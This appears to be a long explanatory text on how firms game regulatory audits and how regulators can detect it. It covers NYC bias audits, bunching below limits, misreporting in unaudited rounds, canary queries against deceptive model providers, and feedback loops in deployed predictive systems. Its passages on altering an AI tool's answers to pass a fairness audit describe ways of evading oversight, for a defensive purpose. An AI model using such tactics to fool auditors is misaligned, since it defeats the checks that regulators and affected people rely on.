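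Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had posted an audit, so none of the 17 potential violations is a missing audit. They concern the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies published the results. One company may account for several.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. But 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department, so a shortage of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply. The city agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but would not commit to a full investigation of the 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries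 out these bias audits and could gain business from stricter enforcement.

### What the published audits leave out

A company can post its audit on time and still leave readers unable to judge the tool. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published by November 2024. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. If $a$ applicants belong to a group, $s$ of them were selected and another $x$ applicants might belong to it, the group's true selection rate is somewhere in the range

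$$\frac{s}{a+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{a+x}.$$

Suppose that, in addition to the 100 women of whom 40 advanced, another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27% (if none of the 50 advanced) to 60% (if all did). With the men's rate at 50%, the reported ratio is 0.8, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

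By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where every unidentified applicant belonged to the group in question. If the unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure would be 28%. Many applicants choose not to state their race, so missing data is not evidence that an employer hid anything.

Auditors also made different choices about data and definitions. The law lets them use test data when there are too few real applicants, and one audit used randomly generated scores, which don't measure how the tool treats people. Another reported the same selection rate for every group. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, as the law requires. An employer may also post an audit based on other employers' applicants, and readers often couldn't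 tell how much of the data came from that employer.

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier study, which found nine low ratios out of 386, because an audit contains many ratios and is included in the 53% if even one is below 0.8. The 53% figure weakens the idea that employers publish only flattering results, though it doesn't show what the unpublished audits contain.

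Some employers and auditors posted the new report at the same web address as the previous year's, which erased the earlier results. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. An outside monitor should save a dated copy of every report it finds. Otherwise it cannot tell whether the tool improved or the auditor changed the method.

### Inconsistent reports under the Digital Services Act

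The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove or restrict users' content, and the European Commission publishes them in the DSA Transparency Database. Trujillo and colleagues (2025) audited the database and found inconsistencies in what platforms reported, but they did not establish whether these were deliberate.

A platform that misunderstood a field on the form can produce the same inconsistent record as one that wanted to hide something. The direction of the errors may help distinguish the two, because honest mistakes should sometimes make a platform look worse than it is. Errors that nearly always make the platform look better, and that began when someone started using the figures, would be more suspicious. The pollution and banking studies could provide stronger evidence because the incentive changed from one day or quarter to the next,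 so the researchers could check whether conduct changed with it.

### The sign that each kind of adaptation leaves

Each sign in the table is a reason to investigate, and each has an innocent explanation that the investigator should check first.

| What the firm changes | Observable sign | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Results are better when someone measures, especially if the firm is close to a limit | The measured days differ in some other way, such as the season |
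| Definitions | One category shrinks as a neighbouring one grows, while independent outcomes stay the same | New guidance, or more complete records |
| Population reported on | Missing cases become more common where results would be bad | Faulty equipment, or people who decline to answer |
| What the inspector sees | The cases that inspectors usually check improve much more than others | The firm started with the faults it knew about |
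| Whether the rule applies | Few firms report a covered system although many buy one, or their use of it stops just short of the legal definition | The firms really do use it in a minor role |
| Real conduct | Reported figures and independent outcomes improve together, including where nobody measures | Every firm improved, regulated or not |

The last row can be good news, but the investigator should also check whether the harm has moved to another place or group, as it did when Meta blocked ads in Taiwan.

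When a rule sets a numerical limit, firms that manipulate definitions or leave out cases may cause bunching, an unexplained concentration of reported values just on the permitted side of the limit. Suppose a regulator investigates any insurer whose clinicians find 12 or more wrong refusals in a monthly sample of 80. If the true share is 10% at every insurer, then among 1,000 honest reports about 176 should show 10 or 11 wrong refusals, and about 74 should show 12 or 13. If the regulator instead receives 230 reports in the first range and 20 in the second, some insurers are probably reclassifying wrong refusals to stay below 12. The regulator needs many reports to detect this, because an honest insurer could also report 11.

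## Design checks that a firm cannot prepare for

To detect bunching, a regulator needs to know how many reports would fall on each side of the limit if nobody manipulated them. This was easy with the 1,000 invented reports, because every insurer had the same true share of wrong refusals. Real insurers have different shares, so the regulator has to estimate the distribution without manipulation from the reports it receives.

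### Measuring the excess below a limit

The usual method, which a World Bank blog post describes, starts with a window around the limit where firms could have moved their figures. The regulator fits a smooth curve to the counts outside the window and extends it across the window. If $n_j$ reports show $j$ wrong refusals and the curve predicts $c_j$, the excess below the limit and the shortfall above it are

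$$B = \sum_{j \text{ just below}} (n_j - c_j), \qquad M = \sum_{j \text{ just above}} (c_j - n_j).$$

In the earlier example, an investigation starts at 12 wrong refusals. There are 54 more reports than expected at 10 and 11 (230 − 176), and 54 fewer at 12 and 13 (74 − 20). The equal amounts suggest that insurers reclassified just enough wrong refusals to stay below 12.

The result depends on the assumption that honest reports would follow a smooth curve through the window. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) warns that collecting more reports reduces the effect of chance but cannot correct a wrong curve.

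Bunching is also better evidence about a market than about one firm. An insurer that sends 12 reports a year, with a true share of 10%, would have none at 12 or 13 in about 40% of years. The regulator may learn that some insurers manipulate their counts without learning which ones.

### Ruling out rounding and honest targeting

People like round numbers, so reports can pile up at a limit of 10% or €1 million for reasons unrelated to the rule. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) points out that attributing the whole pile to the rule overstates the rule's effect. One remedy is to measure how much reports pile up at similar round numbers where no rule applies, and subtract that amount.

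A limit that moves gives a better test. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, studied more than 500,000 purchases by Colombian public bodies, which can use faster and less competitive procedures when a purchase's estimated value is below certain limits. These buyers are not firms, but they also gain by staying below a limit. Just below the lower of two limits, the researchers found 49,631 more purchases than their curve predicted. This excess was 86% of all purchases valued within 5% below the limit. Across 80 versions of the curve and window, it ranged from about 42,000 to 59,000.

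The Colombian limits depend on each body's budget and rise every January with the minimum wage. The excess moved with them, which a preference for round numbers would not explain. The researchers found no excess at the previous year's limit, and public bodies bunched at their own limit but not at the limits for bodies with other budgets. Consulting contracts, which require a competition at any value, showed no excess below the higher limit. Some other exempt purchases piled up slightly, mostly at the exact limit, perhaps because officials use it as a convenient budget figure. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimate that this effect accounts for at most roughly a tenth of the total.

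A regulator could copy this test by moving its trigger from 12 wrong refusals to 14 for a year. If the shortfall at 12 and 13 disappears and a new one appears at 14 and 15, the trigger is probably the cause.

An organisation may also target a limit honestly, by doing what the rule encourages. A public body may buy fewer desks to stay under the limit, and an insurer may improve its tool until its clinicians find only 11 wrong refusals. An investigator has to look at what happens afterwards to distinguish these organisations from manipulators.

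In Colombia, a contract can grow by up to 50% after the award. Of the contracts bunched below the higher limit, 46.2% eventually exceeded it. They had attracted about half as many bidders as those just above the limit (3.5 against 7.0). Contracts often grow for ordinary reasons, though. Later additions were 4.8 percentage points more common among the bunched contracts than among those just above the limit, a gap that chance could explain. The gap was 9.8 points when the bunched contracts were compared with others of the same value, which is harder to attribute to chance. The pattern fits deliberately low estimates, but it does not prove that any particular buyer made one.

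For the insurers, independent clinicians could reread files classed as correct refusals. If they find more mistakes in months with 10 or 11 reported wrong refusals than in months with 6 or 7, someone has probably been reclassifying files, because honest improvement would not produce that difference.

### Clearer rules and closer clustering

Clustering near a limit can increase because measurement has improved. Suppose 14% of refusals at each of several insurers are wrong, and the limit is 15%. With samples of 80 refusals, most of the reported error rates will fall between 6% and 22% by chance. With samples of 800, most will fall between 12% and 16%, so more will be close to the limit even though no insurer has changed its conduct.

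*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) uses a simulation to distinguish firms' conduct from a regulator's measurement of it. In each market, 80 firms choose among seven strategies, ranging from doing more than a rule requires to openly breaking it. The firms learn which strategies are profitable and copy successful competitors. Conduct clustering is the share of firms whose actual risk is just inside the legal limit, while signal clustering is the share whose risk appears to be just inside it when the regulator measures it imperfectly.

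| Simulated result | Vague fixed rules | Clear fixed rules | Clear rules with extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct clustering | 0.367 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| Signal clustering | 0.281 | 0.403 | 0.373 |
| Harm to consumers | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.177 |

Clearer rules raised signal clustering by 0.122 but conduct clustering by only 0.044. A regulator who saw only the signal would have greatly overestimated how much firms had changed their conduct.

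The design in the last column adds randomised audit margins, which make it harder for a firm near the limit to predict an audit, and an outcome check, which prompts a review when consumers seem to be harmed, even if the firm is within the limit. The regulator also adjusts the rule over time. Harm was 0.025 lower than under clear fixed rules with the same expected audit budget. Most of this reduction came from the outcome check. In a smaller set of runs, removing it raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomisation raised harm only to 0.179.

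The extra checks brought harm back to about the level under vague rules. The harm figure leaves out what firms lose by not knowing what the law requires, so this result doesn't make vague rules a good policy. The simulation assumes that firms copy one another more readily when rules are clear. It shows that clearer rules could cause clustering, but it is weak evidence of how strong the effect would be among real insurers.

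### Misreporting in unaudited rounds or on thin evidence

The outcome check works only if somebody verifies the outcomes. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (2026), Burnat and Davidson simulate a firm that reports a figure in each of 12 rounds and an auditor who verifies some of them. In an audited round, the auditor flags the report if

$$|\hat{m} - m| > \varepsilon + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{m}(1-\hat{m})}{n}},$$

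where $\hat{m}$ is the reported figure, $m$ the true one, $n$ the number of cases behind the report and $\varepsilon$ any extra tolerance, which the main tests set to zero. The square-root term allows for chance, so the tolerance widens as the number of cases falls. For a reported figure of 0.5, it is 0.031 with 1,000 cases and 0.098 with 100.

A firm can exploit this rule by misreporting in rounds that nobody audits, or by reducing the evidence until its misreport is within the tolerance. Suppose the insurer wrongly refuses 10% but reports 7%. If the report covers 1,000 files, the tolerance is 1.6 percentage points and the auditor flags it. If the insurer leaves out 900 of those files, perhaps because each lacks a document, the tolerance grows to 5 points and the report passes.

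Burnat and Davidson ran each combination of strategy and audit policy 30 times. These are the main results for a misreport of 0.05:

| What the firm does | Audit policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misreports in every round, with 1,000 cases | Any of the five tested | Caught at the first audit |
| Misreports only when it knows there will be no audit | Any of the five tested | Never caught |
| Misreports with only 100 cases | A fixed set of audit rounds | Never caught |
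| Misreports with only 100 cases | More audits after a suspicious gap | Never caught |
| Misreports with only 100 cases | At least 500 cases required | Caught at the first audit |

In the fourth row, the auditor noticed a gap and increased the number of audits from two to eight, but every audit then found the same gap within the same wide tolerance. Extra audits could not make up for too little evidence, and a minimum sample size did not address misreporting between audits.

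Another simulated firm calculated its figure in five ways each round and reported the most favourable result. In audits every third round, its reports were too favourable by 0.045 on average. A firm might defend any one of those calculations, so the regulator should set the definition of the figure before the first report.

A different test kept the policy public but hid which four of the 12 rounds the auditor had drawn for audit. One firm misreported in every round, while another guessed which four these were and reported honestly only in those. The auditor caught both firms in all 30 runs. This was expected for the guessing firm, which escapes only if it guesses all four rounds correctly, a 1 in 495 chance.

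Both firms were greedy, however, whereas a firm that misreports in just one of the 12 rounds has a two-thirds chance of escaping four random audits. Secrecy makes repeated misreporting risky, but a regulator who worries about one important report, such as the one that decides a licence renewal, should audit that report every time.

The benchmark uses synthetic data, and the auditor always learns the true figure. The simulated firms have no profits or penalties, so the results cannot show which strategy a real firm would choose. The results also do not indicate how common such conduct is.

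### Unannounced inspections in Chilean fish markets

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a field experiment that supplies some of the missing evidence about incentives. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake each September, when the fish reproduce. For the 2015 ban, the researchers worked with the national fish service to vary inspections at random among groups of market vendors. Of the 83 groups assigned to inspections, 39 got a predictable schedule and 44 an unpredictable one. The researchers also varied how often inspectors came. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

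The inspectors did not know about the study. Researchers posed as shoppers and tried to buy hake to observe sales that a vendor would hide from an official.

Predictable inspections became less effective over time as vendors moved their sales to other days and markets. Frequent inspections also worked less well than infrequent ones. Each visit showed vendors how inspectors searched, and many learned to hide the hake and sell it to customers who asked.

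The ban lasted only a month, and in the researchers' model, frequent visits could become the better policy again in the long run. The findings from fish stalls also may not apply to insurance software. But if a regulator always asks for the same 12 fields from the same database, insurers will learn which fields to tidy, so the regulator should vary what it checks as well as when. Unpredictable visits cost more because inspectors have to be available for longer periods.

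### Canary queries

An unannounced test doesn't help if the firm can recognise it. The firm can then correct only the cases being tested, much as Meta's staff cleaned up the results of searches they expected regulators to run.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, show how little a firm has to change. Suppose an auditor sends 400 requests to the insurer's tool, 200 from each of two groups of patients, and compares the approval rates. Each altered answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, or 0.005. By altering two answers, the insurer can hide a gap of 0.01. In general, it has to alter at least

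$$(|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min}$$

answers, where $d$ is the true gap, $\varepsilon$ the permitted gap and $n_{\min}$ the size of the smaller group. If the smaller group supplies only 40 of the 400 requests, one altered answer is enough.

The auditor can catch such alterations by including canary queries, which are test cases that the firm cannot recognise as tests and whose true answers the auditor already knows. Here, the true answer is the decision the tool gives ordinary patients, whether or not that decision was right. If the tool refused a clinic's request but the insurer tells the auditor that the tool approves it, the auditor has caught the deception.

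For $m$ altered answers among $n$ and $k$ canaries, each with a probability $q$ of going unrecognised, the chance of detection is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k.$$

Suppose 20 of 400 requests are canaries (planted test requests) and the insurer cannot recognise any of them ($q = 1$). If it alters two of the 400 answers, the chance of detecting at least one alteration is $1 - 0.995^{20}$, or 9.5%. If it alters 40, the chance is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 87.8%. If the insurer has a 50% chance of recognising each canary ($q = 0.5$), these chances fall to 4.9% and 64.2%.

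Canaries therefore catch large deceptions and miss small ones. To have a 95% chance of catching just two alterations, the auditor would need to know the true answers to about 310 of the 400 requests. (That figure comes from an exact count, because the formula is less accurate when canaries make up most of the test.)

An insurer keeps records of its past decisions, so it could look up each test request and answer honestly whenever it found a match. To prevent this, the auditor could collect the insurer's answers first and then send the canary requests through an ordinary clinic. The auditor would need to send them before the next software update, or an honest insurer might seem to have lied.

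### Audits that hide which cases count

Godinot and colleagues propose making the firm answer many more requests than the auditor will use. The insurer and the auditor agree on, say, 2,000 requests. The insurer runs them all through its tool and sends the auditor a digest, a short code calculated from the answers that will expose any later change to them. The auditor then draws 400 of the requests at random and retrieves only those answers.

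The auditor retrieves answers using a cryptographic method called private information retrieval. For each answer, it sends the insurer an encrypted list with a 1 at that answer's position in the table and a 0 everywhere else. The insurer's computer combines the list with the whole table of answers without being able to read the list. The auditor then decrypts the result to get that answer. In the researchers' timings, each retrieval from a table large enough for about a million yes-or-no answers took roughly a millisecond.

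A hypothetical example shows why this makes deceit riskier. Suppose the permitted gap between two equally large groups is 10 points, the insurer's true gap is 11, and the tool approves about half the requests. If the insurer knew which 400 requests counted, it could be certain to pass by altering two answers. The chance that 20 canaries would expose it would be 9.5%.

With the hidden draw, the insurer could alter ten of the 2,000 answers to bring the gap in the whole list down to 10 points. Ten in 2,000 is the same proportion as two in 400, so the canaries are no more likely to reveal the changes. But a random sample would still show a gap above 10 points about half the time. To pass 95% of the time, the insurer would have to alter about 85 answers, which would bring the gap down to about 2.5 points and raise the chance of detection to 58%.

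The same randomness would cause an honest insurer with a true gap of 9 points to fail this test about 40% of the time. The auditor should use a larger sample or allow for chance before calling a result a failure, although either change would also reduce how much a dishonest firm has to overcorrect.

Godinot and colleagues simulated firms that tried to hide half of their unfairness, using three datasets and seven ways of dividing people into groups. For racial groups in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the number of altered answers rose from 39 to 156, and the chance of catching the firm with 20 canaries rose from 37% to 60%. For a dataset of social media posts in which the smaller group made up 8% of cases, the chance of catching the firm with 50 canaries rose only from 1.5% to 3%.

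These gains may be overestimated. The researchers used a cautious formula for how many alterations a firm needs to pass, and a real firm might manage with fewer. In all seven settings, the published number of alterations is about enough to remove the whole gap. A firm willing to accept a higher risk of failing would alter less and be harder to catch.

A regulator without cryptographers could get much of the same protection by having the insurer deposit all 2,000 answers with a notary before the regulator draws the 400. The insurer would learn afterwards which requests were drawn, so the regulator would need a new list next time. With either method, the insurer knows the full list and could prepare special answers for it. The results also mean little unless the list resembles ordinary requests. Neither method helps where a firm decides whether it needs an audit, as employers do under New York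 City's Local Law 144.

### Comparing official reports with users' own records

Patients have evidence that the insurer cannot edit: the letters it sent them. The shoppers in Chile provided similar evidence about vendors, and the researchers linked the shoppers' daily reports to the inspectors' logbooks. The data an online platform shares can also differ from what its users experience. Godinot and colleagues cite studies of TikTok's official interface for supplying data to researchers as examples.

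Suppose again that the insurer relabels a quarter of its refusals as "returned for further information" and reports a refusal rate of 15% instead of 20%. A patient group recruits 400 patients as they submit their requests, before a refusal can influence who takes part. Each patient agrees to share the insurer's decision letter, and about 80 receive what amounts to a refusal. If the true rate were 15%, the group would expect 60 refusals, and the probability of seeing 80 or more would be below 1%.

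Matching individual letters to the insurer's records is more conclusive than comparing the two rates. Of the 80 refused patients, about 20 should appear in the records as "returned for further information". An investigator can read those patients' letters to see whether the insurer asked for anything. Even letters from self-selected volunteers can prove that particular records are false, but they cannot show how common false records are.

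The patient group should keep its members' names from the insurer until the group has collected the letters, because the insurer could otherwise treat those members better than everyone else. Patients need to know who will read their medical details. An investigator usually needs only the case number, the date and the decision.

### Secrecy and fair notice

A firm can reasonably object to secret checks. It has to know what the law requires before anyone can fairly punish it, and a regulator that chooses its targets in secret could single out a firm it dislikes.

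Keeping the standard public and the selection private answers most of this objection. Xufeng He recommends randomising who gets inspected without creating hidden legal duties. Similarly, Burnat and Davidson's benchmark drew the audit rounds privately but did not hide the policy. A poor result on the outcome check should normally lead to a review, not an automatic penalty, and the firm should receive reasons and be able to challenge them.

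An insurance regulator could publish its definition of a wrong refusal, the number of audits it will carry out each year and how it selects them. It could deposit the list of audit dates with a court before the year begins and publish the list at the end, so that insurers can confirm that the regulator kept to the dates it drew.

Some notice is useful to a regulator, because an insurer, for example, may need a few days to find staff who can explain a file. The regulator can demand a copy of the records at once, so that the insurer has no time to rewrite them, and schedule the interviews for the following week.

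Secret checks also become predictable with use, because insurers can tell each other which questions they received, and a canary that appears in three audits is easy to recognise in the fourth. The regulator therefore has to budget for new test cases every year.

### Minimum sample sizes and small firms

Requiring at least 500 cases caught the simulated firm that avoided detection by reporting only 100, but it would also flag any honest firm that had fewer than 500. An insurer with 10,000 members instead of 400,000 would refuse about 100 requests a month if its tool and members were otherwise similar. Its quarterly report could cover about 300 refusals at most, so it would fail the check every quarter.

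A fixed sample size also burdens small insurers more. Reviewing 500 files at 20 minutes each takes about 167 hours whether an insurer has 10,000 members or 400,000, so the smaller insurer would pay 40 times as much per member. If the requirement drives small insurers out of the market, their patients may end up with a larger insurer whose tool is no better.

Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that a fixed minimum sample size cannot distinguish a firm that leaves cases out from one that has few cases. They suggest tracking the sample size over time. A fall from 1,000 files to 100 needs an explanation if the number of refusals stays the same, but a steady 100 from a small insurer does not.

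The regulator can also ask what share of the cases the report covers. If the small insurer reviews all 300 of its refusals, there is no sampling error, although the clinicians can still make mistakes. The benchmark's rule would give that report the same tolerance as one based on a sample of 300 from 12,000. A fairer rule would require a review of 500 files or every refusal, whichever is fewer.

If a small insurer cannot afford to review every refusal, the regulator could combine results from several quarters or keep a running total, as in a CUSUM. At 50 files a quarter, reaching 500 files would take two and a half years, and a serious decline could go unnoticed for much of that time. The regulator could shorten the wait by paying for some of the reviews itself, which would also take the choice of clinicians away from the insurer.

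## Detect feedback loops and behaviour that systems learn in use

A system can distort its own records without anyone trying to cheat, because its decisions determine which data the organisation collects next. Suppose the insurer's program sends fraud auditors to the clinics with the most recorded fraud. The auditors find fraud only where they look, so recorded fraud rises at those clinics and the program sends the auditors back. After a year, the records make it look as if the program chose the right clinics.

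### Patrols that follow their own records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this kind of loop in software that uses past incidents to decide where police patrol. Its simplest model has one officer and two districts. Each day the officer visits one district, chosen at random with a probability equal to its share of recorded incidents. Only incidents that the officer discovers enter the records.

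Suppose crime is equally common in both districts, but the records start with six incidents in district A and four in district B. The officer spends 60% of days in A and so, on average, finds 60% of new incidents there. After 100 more incidents, the records should show about 66 in A and 44 in B. The gap has grown from 2 to 22, which looks like much stronger evidence that A is more dangerous, even though the crime rates are equal.

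A's share of the patrols doesn't grow on average, but nothing corrects it. Early luck moves it up or down until it settles at a value drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4. It has only about a one in five chance of settling within five points of the correct 50%. A longer history makes the error more likely to persist. If the records had started at 600 and 400, A's share would almost certainly stay close to 60%.

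If the true crime rates differ even slightly, the model eventually sends all patrols to the district with the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues show that this happens when the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. But by a rough calculation, if each district started with 100 records, one officer would take nearly 8,000 years to begin visiting B twice as often as A.

The feedback loop develops faster when the differences between districts are larger and when old records drop out of the data sooner. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California, where old records dropped out gradually, patrols converged on one of two districts over 1,000 simulated days, although that district's share of the drug use justified only 56.7% of them. Adding incidents reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it.

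The remedy is to discard a share of each district's discovered incidents equal to its share of the patrols. With the officer in A on 60% of days and a crime rate of $\lambda$, the average number of incidents kept per day is

$$0.6 \times \lambda \times 0.4 = 0.24\lambda \text{ in A}, \qquad 0.4 \times \lambda \times 0.6 = 0.24\lambda \text{ in B}.$$

The two districts now add records at the same rate, so the initial gap matters less over time. Instead of discarding data, the police could weight each incident by one divided by the chance of a visit, as the insurer does with its sampled refusals.

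The remedy also worked in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changes to the program, though the predictions remained noisy. The remedy assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate in both districts. If officers are more likely to record the same offence in A, the records will still overstate A's share of crime even when patrols are equal.

### When retraining settles down

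Retraining on such records can make a system chase its own effects. Perdomo and colleagues write $D(\theta)$ for the data that appear when an organisation uses a model with settings $\theta$. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it causes:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\, \ell(z;\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on a case $z$. Retraining a stable model on its own data gives the same model back. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to reach such a model if

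$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the settings move by one unit, the distribution of cases moves by at most $\varepsilon$ units.
- $\gamma$ describes how sharply the loss curves upwards as the settings move away from the best fit. A sharper curve keeps the retrained model from moving far.
- $\beta$ limits how much a change in the data or the settings can change the slope of the loss, which determines where retraining moves the model.

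Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so the condition is that this factor is less than one.

Suppose a lender charges more interest when it predicts more defaults, and the higher interest itself causes some defaults, so that the default rate is 10% plus half the predicted rate. If the lender starts by predicting 10%, then 15% of borrowers default. It retrains and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. After the next retraining, 18.75% default, and the rate eventually settles at 20%. With squared error as the loss, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the limit is 1, and the sensitivity of 0.5 is below it. If each extra percentage point of predicted default caused 1.2 points of actual default, the default rate would instead go from 22% to 36% to 54%, and keep rising.

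The stable model predicts that 20% of borrowers will default, and 20% do, so a monitor that compares predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong, even though the extra interest has doubled the number of defaults. A model that predicted 0% for everyone would do better by the lender's own measure, average squared error. Its error would be 0.10, because only 10% would default, compared with 0.16 for the stable model. Retraining would move the lender away from this better model, because it underpredicts defaults by ten percentage points.

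Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond weakly to the model. In this example, their bound allows a gap of 50 percentage points between the two, which is too large to be reassuring. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model is the worst one available, even though $\varepsilon$ is below the limit and retraining converges to that model.

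### Cut-offs and systems that keep learning

The condition also requires the data to change smoothly with the model, which a cut-off prevents. Suppose a hospital treats every patient whose predicted risk is at least 50%, the treatment always works and untreated patients always fall ill. If the model predicts 100% for every patient, nobody falls ill, so the retrained model predicts 0%. The hospital then treats nobody, everyone falls ill, and the next model predicts 100% again. No stable model exists in this case. The insurer's refusal line is also a cut-off, so the theorem does not guarantee that retraining its tool will lead to a stable model.

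Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, avoid this problem by choosing at random among several models. In the hospital example, one model could predict a 49% risk of illness and another 51%. If each is used for half the patients, half of all patients fall ill, and no single model would fit the combined data much better. The mixture is therefore close to stable, but it doesn't help a doctor tell which patients are at risk.

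Finding a stable mixture takes many releases. The new method needs roughly $d\ln(1/\delta)$ releases for a model with $d$ adjustable numbers and a tolerance of $\delta$, ignoring factors the formula omits. With 20 adjustable numbers and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 92 releases, or nearly eight years of monthly updates. Earlier methods needed far more at small tolerances.

Farina and Perdomo had already proved that a broad class of online learning methods, which update a model after every case or every day, also produces a stable mixture, whatever the cut-offs. The guarantee applies to an even mixture of all the versions so far. A firm normally uses only the latest version, so it should not assume that version is stable.

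An organisation that allows online learning should save a dated copy of each version and run the release version alongside the live one to see how much the system has changed. But the live version's decisions affect the cases that both versions receive, so the comparison cannot show how much of that change the system itself caused.

### Add a little noise and look for it later

In a review of 27 papers, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes five kinds of feedback loop, and a monitor may not know which one to look for. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) describes a test that works without this knowledge. The monitor adds a small random amount to each prediction before anyone uses it, then checks whether the next round of predictions depends on that amount. Because the added amount is random, it can affect later predictions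 only through the system's effect on the world.

If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma_\nu$ and the next predictions have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the estimated effect is about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_\nu\sqrt{n}}$$

for $n$ independent cases. Suppose the insurer scores 10,000 doctors each month for fraud risk, the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise has one of 1 point. The standard error is 0.1. If an extra point this month adds 0.3 points next month, the insurer would probably detect it, but an effect of 0.1 could easily be chance. Predicting next month's scores from this month's removes some of the unexplained variation. If that halves $\sigma$, the standard error falls to 0.05.

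More noise also improves the estimate, but as *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) points out, it makes the predictions in use worse. The insurer would then send more auditors to doctors who don't need an audit.

Wager and colleagues tried the test on about 100,000 records from a search engine's classifier. They added artificial feedback to half of the records and recovered the feedback's approximate shape. Because the feedback was artificial, the result doesn't show how often the test finds loops that occur naturally.

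The test also detects only the effect of a doctor's score on that same doctor's later score. If news of the audits makes every doctor in a region bill differently, doctors whose scores the noise raised and those whose scores it lowered will change together, and the test will not detect the change.

### Compare places and periods

To detect an effect that spreads, the insurer has to vary the system's use across whole regions. It could use fraud scores to direct audits in ten regions chosen at random and not in ten others, and carry out the same number of random audits in all 20. Audits directed by the scores will probably find more fraud even if the amount of fraud hasn't changed, so only the random audits can show whether it has. With ten regions in each group, the insurer would detect only a large effect.

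Choosing the regions at random matters. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of a German employment service that tries a new model in some job centres before using it everywhere. Starting in Bavaria would be simpler to organise than picking job centres at random, but Bavaria's labour market may differ from those elsewhere, so the results might not apply to the rest of the country.

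In this example, the model predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time, and the service is more likely to offer those people training. If the training works, acting on the prediction makes it wrong, which is what the service wants. A feedback loop is therefore not always a fault, and whoever monitors the system still has to check whether the loop helps the people concerned.

If the insurer has only one region, it can switch the scores on and off in alternating periods. It should leave a gap after each switch, because doctors may still be reacting to audits from before the switch.

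### Test predictions before building the model

An organisation can look for one kind of loop before it has a model. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign one of two predictions to each case at random and compare the outcomes. If the outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the predictions influence them. For outcome rates of $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$, with an average of $\bar{\alpha}$, the minimum number of cases in each group is

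$$N = 3.841 \times \frac{2\,\bar{\alpha}\,(1-\bar{\alpha})}{(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)^2}$$

at a 5% significance level. If 10% of people default after one prediction and 15% after the other, that is 336 people in each group. For rates of 10% and 11%, it is about 7,200.

These minimums are too low for reliable detection. With that many people, the expected difference only just reaches significance, so a test would miss the effect about half the time. An organisation that wanted an 80% chance of detection would need roughly twice as many people. The formula also assumes that predictions affect everyone equally, so the test could miss a loop that helps one group and harms another.

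Random predictions can hurt people if staff act on them, and the earlier objections to random decisions also apply. Testing before release limits the harm to a few hundred people, but only if the effect is large enough to detect in a group that small.

### Swap the predictions and watch who arrives

A system can also change which cases it receives next. If a lender approves most applications from young people, more young people may apply. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for this, which divides cases into groups, gives each group a fixed prediction for a set period, and then swaps the predictions. If a group grows whenever its members are approved and stops growing when they aren't, the approvals are probably attracting applicants, because an outside trend should not reverse at every swap.

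In simulations with 100,000 cases each, the test usually detected strong loops but often missed weak ones. It also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs with no loop, although the researchers had set the significance level at 1%. They describe this rate as low, but it would probably be too high for an insurer that planned to withdraw a tool after an alarm. The test detected no loops in records of credit-card transactions, where only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent.

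The researchers added feedback loops artificially because they knew of no real dataset with a confirmed one. In real use, the test would require an organisation to give some people predictions it knows to be wrong.

DDM, an ordinary drift detector that flags a rising error rate, missed every simulated feedback loop because the loops did not make the model less accurate. ADWIN, another ordinary detector, monitored the inputs and found most of the loops when paired with a model that caused drift, but it could not distinguish a loop from an outside change.

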